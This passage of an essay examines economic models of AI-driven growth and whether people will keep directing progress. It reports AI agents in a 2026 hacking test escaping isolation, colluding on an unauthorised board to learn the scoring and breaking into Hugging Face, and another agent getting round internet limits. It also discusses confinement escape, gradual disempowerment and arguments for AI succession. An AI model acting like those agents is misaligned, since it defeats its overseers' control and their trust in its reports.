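
The historical estimate has a serious weakness. Nobody has records of which tasks firms had automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list essential tasks for each sector and estimate what percentage of each task machines did in a given year. From these estimates, they calculated that private business automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. ChatGPT may well be accurate about when combine harvesters replaced threshing by hand, but its estimate of the share of factory management done by machines in 1957 is much harder to trust.

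The baseline depends directly on these answers. It is the growth in labour-augmenting productivity, 2.3 per cent a year, minus the automation rate divided by 1 − σ:

2.3 − 1.7/0.7 ≈ −0.1

If the true automation rate was half as high, the baseline rises to 1.1 per cent a year and the minimum gap between machines and workers falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The table of results doesn't show how much growth would have been lost in that case. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti described the use of ChatGPT as the key "weak link" in their results. They put the gap at 5 points or more across sectors in January, and at 3 or more in March. History makes it fairly certain that automation contributed a lot to growth, but the 87 per cent figure is too uncertain to rely on.

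### Two simulations of the future

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI automates both at the same rate. They simulate two cases, which they regard as extremes:

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
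|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | unlimited, if machines can do every task |

In the slow case, AI continues the automation of the past seventy years, and most people would hardly notice the acceleration. In the fast case, growth in 2040 would be about five times its historical rate. Neither the unlimited income nor Roodman's infinite output is a forecast.

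After 2100, growth in the slow case depends on whether some tasks always stay with people. If 3 per cent of them do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year "via introspection". People would then set the pace of growth almost entirely, even though machines did 97 per cent of the tasks. Performing a symphony is a small-scale example, since it takes as many players and minutes as it did a century ago, however productive the rest of the economy has become.

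However, growth would slow only after a very large gain in income. If the share of tasks that people do fell from 19 to 3 per cent, and everyone worked on that 3 per cent, the model's equations imply that income per person would reach about 18 times its present level, even if people got no better at anything. A permanent weak link would therefore limit progress much less than the small figures for software and remote work suggest.

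We may not be able to tell for a long time whether some essential tasks will always need people. In the slow case, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything. Nearly all income would eventually go to workers if people keep some essential tasks, because their labour would be the scarce input, and to the owners of machines if machines can do every task.

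The very long-run results are fragile. In the version of the slow case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there, growth eventually settles at:

Φ*n* / (1 − Φ)

Here *n* is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback from ideas to automation and back. Like *r* in the simple model of AI research, Φ leads to an explosion when it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year, which gives long-run growth of 19 per cent, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. With Φ at 0.9, long-run growth is 9 per cent. If the population stops growing, as the United Nations expects it to in the 2080s, long-run growth is zero. In the fast case, Φ is about 2, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

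Jones has kept revising his numbers. In his May 2026 slides, growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent, up from just under 10 in March, while the slow case hardly changes. He expects the near term to be closer to the slow case. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his view that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. Other economists disagree about the size of even a modest effect. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7.

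AI could be important even if its effect on growth were modest. Jones suggests that electricity, engines and computers may have kept American growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next invention to do so. If ideas keep getting harder to find, machines could end up doing most of the research while the pace of progress stayed the same.

### Evidence from software

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has raised output much more in writing code than in the other tasks involved. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

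Suppose that coding output really rose by 180 per cent and nothing else changed. In the task model with σ at 0.3, a 30 per cent rise in releases then implies that coding accounted for about half the cost of a release. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 35 per cent, so developers would already have had most of the benefit. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 56 per cent.

The gap has other possible explanations. Developers may use AI to write code that isn't worth releasing, or to work on larger projects that take longer to finish. The 180 per cent figure is also the top of a range. Downloads also depend on how much software people want, so doubling the number of apps may not double downloads, even if the new apps are good.

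More code can also create more work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), by Hao He and colleagues, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain was temporary. Their code stayed more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checkers, and these problems slowed later work. Here AI made the weak link worse, because people had more code to understand and repair.

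Something similar has happened in mathematics, where AI can write manuscripts much faster than mathematicians can read them. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, and that they earn more, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and when a machine speeds up one part, the rest can become more valuable. Jones expects drivers for firms like Uber to do worse, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

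All of this evidence is early. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that current language models have been in commercial use only briefly, and that any lasting effects would take years to appear in output or productivity data. The effects of previous technologies often took decades to appear, because firms first had to reorganise their work. The gap between code and releases could therefore narrow once companies learn to test, review and sell software as quickly as they can now write it.

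### Experiments that take a fixed time

In the natural sciences, faster thinking would not shorten some delays. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have been authorised only two days earlier.

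Some experiments are slower still. The biologist Richard Lenski has followed twelve populations of bacteria since 1988 to see how they evolve. After some fifteen years and about 31,000 generations, one population became able to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The bacteria went through six or seven generations a day, and a more intelligent experimenter could not have made them divide much faster under the same conditions.

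However, a long delay doesn't always slow the pace of progress. Suppose every medicine needs seven years of trials, and AI starts to supply ten times as many good candidates. After seven years, ten times as many new medicines could arrive every year, if there were enough volunteers, clinics and money to test them all at once.

The delay matters more where each experiment depends on the result of the last. If a research group alternates between six months of thinking and a six-month experiment, instant thinking would double its speed. To go faster still, it would need shorter or fewer experiments. AI could reduce the number by choosing experiments that make several others unnecessary. If this halved the number of experiments, the group would work four times as fast as it did originally, even though each experiment still took six months.

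### Faster automation and ways round a bottleneck

Critics of the slow forecasts mostly accept that weak links exist but expect them to disappear sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' view that production bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. σ matters less in this dispute than it first appears, because if machines can do every task, human labour is no longer a weak link, whatever σ is.

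The blogger Bayesian Investor makes this argument about Jones's newer figures, expecting the economy to grow by at least 30 per cent in 2040 rather than the 13 per cent in Jones's fast case. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to arrive around 2030, and so thinks that by about then machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

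One strong reason given for doubting the slow forecast is that its data end between 2017 and 2023, so they provide very little evidence about systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. Earlier machines had to be built separately for each task, which could explain why the last tasks took so long to automate.

The step from software to robots is weaker. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's time horizons and claims that the same trend will extend to physical work, but METR's tasks mostly involve software. Moravec noticed long ago that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are hard for them, because evolution improved our bodies for such things over millions of years. So the slow evolution that makes people look outdated in step 1 of the argument also gave them some of the skills that are hardest for machines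 to copy. Self-driving cars are another reason for caution. In 2005, robot cars completed a long desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Jones notes that the transition to driverless cars has already taken more than twenty years.

Building enough robots would also take time. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most of them were arms that repeat a few movements. If their number doubled every year, it would take nearly eight years to reach a billion, still well below the number of human workers. So even if a capable robot went on sale in 2030, people would probably do much of the world's physical work until late in that decade. That delay of years is still much shorter than the many decades assumed in the slow simulation.

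In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give the general case for much faster economic growth. Today a country can add machines much faster than workers, so each additional machine adds less than the last. If AI could do the workers' jobs, people could double both the machines and the AI workers, which would double output. Some of that output could be invested in the next doubling, and better ideas would add to the gain each time. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI that can broadly substitute for human labour could plausibly make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as now. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they also thought high confidence in such growth was unwarranted.

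Jones and Tonetti reach a similar result when they assume that machines do every task at the speed of the computer industry. Jones says that growth can accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, and that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. The disagreement is therefore mainly about when machines will take over the last essential tasks. History offers little guidance on this because no earlier machine came close to doing all of them.

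People can also get round a bottleneck by making the slow step unnecessary, as digital cameras did with developing film. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by treating new methods as new ways of doing old tasks, as the ox and later the tractor were for ploughing. But their forecast bases the speed of such changes on the past, and AI might find new methods faster.

Scientists have already found ways to shorten or avoid some slow work. Biologists often needed months or years in the laboratory to determine the structure of one protein. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, many of them accurately enough to use without an experiment. In mathematics, the software Lean can check a proof that would take a person months to read. The coronavirus vaccine reached the public in eleven months, while the mumps vaccine, the fastest before it, took about four years. Companies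 saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

None of these examples removed the need to test medicines in people, and computer models would have to become far better before they could. But trials differ from the weak links in the argument because volunteers have to supply their bodies and time, while machines could in principle do all the work of running the trial. If trials, bacteria or the electricity supply limited the pace of progress, human work would no longer set it, and neither would AI. Bayesian Investor expects most weak links after 2030 to be of this sort, with energy as the main example.

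Part of the delay is also a choice. A drug takes time to act, but regulators decide how many patients must take it, and for how long, before anyone can sell it. They could accept more risk to approve drugs sooner, as they did for some AIDS drugs in the early 1990s, or ask for longer trials if AI produced unfamiliar medicines. People would therefore still influence the pace of medical progress even if they no longer did any of the research.

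## Would people still direct progress, and does it matter?

People might go on directing progress long after machines overtake them at research, because they don't have to be good at research to direct it. In medicine, regulators affect the pace of progress when they decide how long trials last, and governments, companies and charities affect its direction when they decide which diseases to study. A health minister can fund work on malaria without being able to read a paper about it.

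But people can direct progress to varying degrees. Suppose an AI system considers 1,000 possible projects, shortlists 20, and lets a research director choose one. By the measure used for the typist, picking one project out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The AI supplies 5.6 bits by cutting the list to 20, and the director supplies the other 4.3. If the AI starts from a million projects, it supplies 15.6 bits and the director still supplies 4.3. Bits don't measure importance, and this calculation leaves out other control the director may have, such as choosing the disease or rejecting the whole list. Still, people could keep making the final choice while deciding less and less of the outcome.

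### Steering instead of rowing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people will keep control. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that we should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that people can shape the effects at many points in between. Many limits on an AI's power also lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

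In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares AI's effect on research to the change from rowing boats to ships with engines. In a rowing boat, the people who row also steer. When engines replaced rowing, ships still needed crews, with specialised jobs deciding where to go and how to get there. He similarly divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the developers can answer for. Writing code was only about a third of the work, and it is the part that AI shortens. He expects AI researchers to build less and evaluate more, because AI is best at tasks whose results are easy to check. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, he predicts more broadly that most future tasks will involve specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

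The comparison with ships has a weakness, because a ship's officers steer it to a port the shipping company has chosen. People could likewise have plenty of jobs steering progress but little say over where it was going.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and don't claim that people will keep control regardless of how people act. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems did what their makers intended. He thinks preventing it will take hard political work. He limits his argument to the period before any sudden break, such as one caused by self-improving AI.

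oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, raises a more specific problem. Its writer understood Narayanan to say in an interview that heads of companies might one day leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If they did, they would still be in charge on paper, but in practice the AI would be giving them a shortlist of one.

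To direct progress, people must also have aims that are their own. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so the prediction may still hold. But an AI that is better than any person at changing people's minds could influence the aims they set for it.

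### Bounded services or agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a way to have superhuman ability without a superhuman agent. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, as a translation program does. In the search for a malaria drug, one service might propose molecules, another might look for side effects, and a third might criticise the plan. People would compare the results and choose. Other services would improve AI itself. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, but none would need aims beyond its task.

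Vinge had already rejected Drexler's earlier proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. He didn't think built-in rules would help either, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted competitors, which competition would favour. These arguments support his claim that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

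However, Drexler's services would have no wish to escape, unlike Vinge's prisoner. Vinge and Drexler therefore disagree partly about what companies will choose to build. Companies have good commercial reasons to build agents with wide discretion, because customers save more time when they can hand over a whole job than when they have to approve every step.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

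The agents were pursuing a good score on a task people had set, not trying to take over the direction of anything, but they used means that nobody had approved. This shows that giving an agent a bounded task does not keep its behaviour within bounds. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* claims that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard", even when the AI does not share its users' aims, and the agents' behaviour is evidence against that claim.

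### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any machine escaping. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaced both, institutions would have less reason to serve them. Taxes are a good example:

1. Most governments today rely heavily on taxing their citizens. They therefore have a reason to educate people, keep them healthy and listen to them.
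2. AI takes over much of the work, and taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages.
3. The government now loses little revenue if its citizens are badly educated or unhappy, but a lot if AI companies do badly.
4. When the two compete for money or electricity, the government has more reason than before to favour the AI companies.
5. Citizens who object have less to bargain with. A strike costs little if few people's work is needed, and AI can replace the soldiers and police who might have refused to act against protesters.

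No one has to intend the result, and each step might look sensible to the people who take it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

They mention that the argument might also apply to research, but leave it out. Companies study what customers will pay for, and workers' wages are a large part of what customers have to spend. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century. Suppose they fell to 10 per cent while the economy grew tenfold. Total wages would rise by two thirds, so workers could afford more. But they could buy only a tenth of what the economy produced with their wages, so companies would have much less reason to do research for them.

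People might still own the other nine tenths, as shareholders or through the state. A smaller group of people might then direct research, but AI would not unless the owners also let it decide how to invest. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners to do this, because companies that insist on close human oversight would be slower than those that do not.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway began producing oil in 1971 and is still a democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped dictators stay in power, but mainly since about 1980. So governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes sometimes keep listening to them, especially if the citizens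 could already vote. Politicians also court pensioners, many of whom do no paid work. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials. AI could remove that need too, so its effects might be worse than oil's.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. People who saw their influence shrinking would organise to resist, and such conflicts have often changed the course of societies. Jedlička also argues that the most serious disruptions may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

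Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail but does not show that it must. The timing of resistance probably matters a great deal, because people can resist more effectively while the economy still needs their work. A slow loss of influence would therefore give them time to organise only if they recognised it early.

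### Can people direct research they can't follow?

Even with responsive institutions, people might not understand their choices well enough to direct research. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how this could happen, because mathematicians confirmed it was correct before anyone fully understood it.

A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but it may not help anyone see why. For example, adding consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A computer can check a proof of this line by line and report only that it is correct. But if we arrange dots in a square, we can see that each new odd number fits around two sides of it and makes the next square. Someone who has seen this knows why the pattern continues and might look for a similar one with cubes, while the computer's report alone would give them no idea what to try next.

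A health minister can direct malaria research without understanding it, because anyone can check whether fewer people are dying of the disease. But if a treatment causes harm only after twenty years, a minister who cannot follow the research behind it may not learn of the mistake until then.

Choosing questions within a field requires more understanding. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly, not by producing a quota of theorems. As a warning, he described how in the 1970s he proved results about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other people left the field. Some had heard that he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought good questions remained, but that he had presented his results in a way that gave others too little to build on. In his later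 work he put much more effort into explaining how he thought.

Thurston was only one person, and he worked at human speed. An AI company that published hundreds of manuscripts at once could have the same effect on many fields. If researchers left those fields, few people would remain who could judge which questions were worth asking.

Narayanan expects new jobs to appear for people who extract understanding from AI's solutions. He also warns against automating peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, because this would let AI control the direction of progress. Reviewers check whether a paper is correct and judge whether it matters, and the warning is convincing only for the second task. The proof checker Lean can verify some mathematics without affecting anyone's priorities. But judgments about which papers matter help decide what journals publish and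 whom universities hire, so an AI that made them would be directing research.

### Does competition make the outcome unavoidable?

Vinge believed that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that progress would continue even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. On this view, it hardly matters whether people want to keep directing progress, because those who insist on doing so will lose to their competitors.

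A simple model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose two companies can either race or pause. Getting ahead is worth *g* to a company, and falling behind costs it the same amount. If either races, there may be an accident that harms both, with an expected cost of *d* to each. The result for one company is then:

| | The other company races | The other company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It races | −*d* | *g* − *d* |
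| It pauses | −*g* − *d* | 0 |

If the other company races, racing is better than pausing. If the other pauses, racing is better only if *g* is greater than *d*. So Vinge is right when the companies think the prize is bigger than the danger. If they think the danger is bigger, each will do what it expects the other to do, so they could both race or both pause.

Expectations then become self-fulfilling. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. Fisher and Severini argue that if AI with human-level abilities does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They also point out that calling it inevitable assumes that such an AI can be built and recognised, that the patterns of the past will continue, and that technology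 will keep growing exponentially.

These are good reasons to reject certainty, but a company that sees a 30 per cent chance of an enormous prize may still race. Adding competitors also makes a pause harder to keep. If ten companies agree to one and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent.

People have held back technologies before, with mixed success. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and researchers resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The most advanced AI might be easier to monitor than biological weapons, because it needs huge data centres and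 chips made with machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms let people build equally dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

Events in 2026 support both sides. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Vinge predicted this behaviour, and it came from a company that says it takes the dangers seriously.

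But companies did pause training. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, it reported in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

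These pauses show that competition does not always force companies to continue. But the pauses were small, and they were responses to specific failures, not to worries about who would direct progress. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, a two-week pause across the whole industry would reduce progress by about half a point. Rivals also kept going. Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September pause.

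Some company heads have asked for coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment. These calls could be insincere, since every company benefits if its rivals slow down. But evaluators could help solve the problem in the model by giving each company reason to believe that the others were really pausing.

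Governments were less willing. According to the Associated Press, Donald Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but that is far from an agreement to slow down.

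Competition makes long pauses difficult, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes them impossible. Vinge qualified his claim that people can't prevent the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small movement can start, and wrote that "we are the initiators". People might therefore still influence how it begins, though he admitted that the right way to do so may not be clear.

### Discovery without discoverers

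Whether losing the role of main driver would be a catastrophe depends on what people lose. They would lose authorship if they no longer made the discoveries, and control if they no longer decided what progress is for. They could lose authorship but keep control, for example by asking machines for cures and deciding how to use them. Extinction would end both, but losing authorship or control doesn't have to lead to extinction.

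Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, argues in Compact that losing authorship of progress would itself be a disaster. He thinks we want science to produce scientists as well as results, because a life spent mastering a difficult subject is valuable and worth admiring in a way that a chatbot could not be. He doesn't think hobbies could replace such work. Surgeons, for example, find purpose in surgery because they believe they are healing the sick. If a machine could do it better, they could no longer believe their work mattered, and surgery would become a kind of game.

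Some evidence suggests that people suffer when nobody needs their work. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile factory closed in 1929. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. But they were also very poor, and people elsewhere still had jobs, so we can't tell how they would have lived if they had been comfortable and everyone else had been idle too.

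Judging by chess, people can still admire human skill after machines surpass it. The world's best players have many fans, even though a program on a phone can beat them. Conti could reply that chess, unlike surgery, was always a game.

Conti's own example raises a more serious problem. If surgeons care about healing, they have a good reason to let a machine operate when it would save more patients. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children, according to the World Health Organization. It would be hard to justify delaying a cure so that a person could have the satisfaction of finding it. His argument is more convincing for philosophy, history and art, where people often value the work as much as the result.

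In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks how people could live well if machines did everything better. He goes further than Conti, because he thinks people could become unnecessary outside work too. They might not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge into their brains. He thinks such a life could still contain pleasure, beauty and interesting experiences. People could also set themselves goals that require their own effort, as they do in games.

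Some purposes would remain because it matters who does something. A woman who asks her father to speak at her wedding wants to hear from him, even if a machine could give a better speech. This partly answers Conti, since the father's speech makes a real difference to someone. But it is less reassuring for a scientist who hoped to change how everyone understands the world.

Bostrom's book deliberately assumes that the transition to advanced AI has gone well and that people live in peace and plenty. It therefore gives reasons to think people could flourish without driving progress themselves, but not without having control. People who depended on machines for everything would be helpless if the machines stopped providing for them.

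### Handing over to successors

Some writers also welcome the loss of control. Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would learn from us, outgrow us and seek their own fortunes while we faded away like ageing parents. In *Robot* (1999), he expected people to live comfortably in the meantime on taxes from companies run by robots. Kulveit and colleagues think this arrangement would leave people with no bargaining power.

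Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. He asked why we would want to keep greater beings subservient when we could be proud of having created them. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, would welcome only a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly prefer it to determine the future in our place. He puts great weight on whether it would be conscious.

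The best argument for this view is that thought, happiness and discovery seem valuable even when they aren't human. If machines could have much more of all three, a future that belonged to them might be better than one that belonged to us. Human evolution offers a comparison, since few people regret that our ape-like ancestors did not remain in charge.

However, nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. If our successors were not conscious, they might make endless discoveries that nobody would enjoy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such a future to a Disneyland without children. The comparison with parents also goes too far, because parents leave their children their own property, not everyone else's, and the world's eight billion people have not agreed to hand over the future. Even if machine lives are valuable, that means only that creating them might be good, not that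 people should disappear to make room for them. Sutton also thinks succession is inevitable, but that wouldn't make it good.

Vinge worried about what our successors would be like, and wrote that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. Superhuman machines might use minds close to ours as components, some of them only to process signals. Such a mind might be very like a person, but so single-minded that today we would put it in a mental hospital. If it could suffer, this outcome could be worse than a world with no people.

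People might also lose control and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures have little influence within the states around them but include many artists producing remarkable work. They don't think it would obviously be bad in itself if human culture as a whole ended up in a similar position. But they regard losing control over the economy as an enormous loss even if nobody becomes poorer, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own aims.

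Losing control is worse than losing authorship, mainly because people might be unable to regain control even if everyone agreed that handing it over had been a mistake. If they gave up research but kept control, they could still tell the machines to leave some problems for them.

But people may struggle to keep control for long if they do no research themselves. Narayanan warns that people who use AI for tasks they have not mastered lose what little skill they had. If nobody does research any more, soon nobody may be able to tell when the machines' research has gone wrong. A society could guard against this by training scientists to reproduce and question some of the machines' results, even if the machines could do the work faster.
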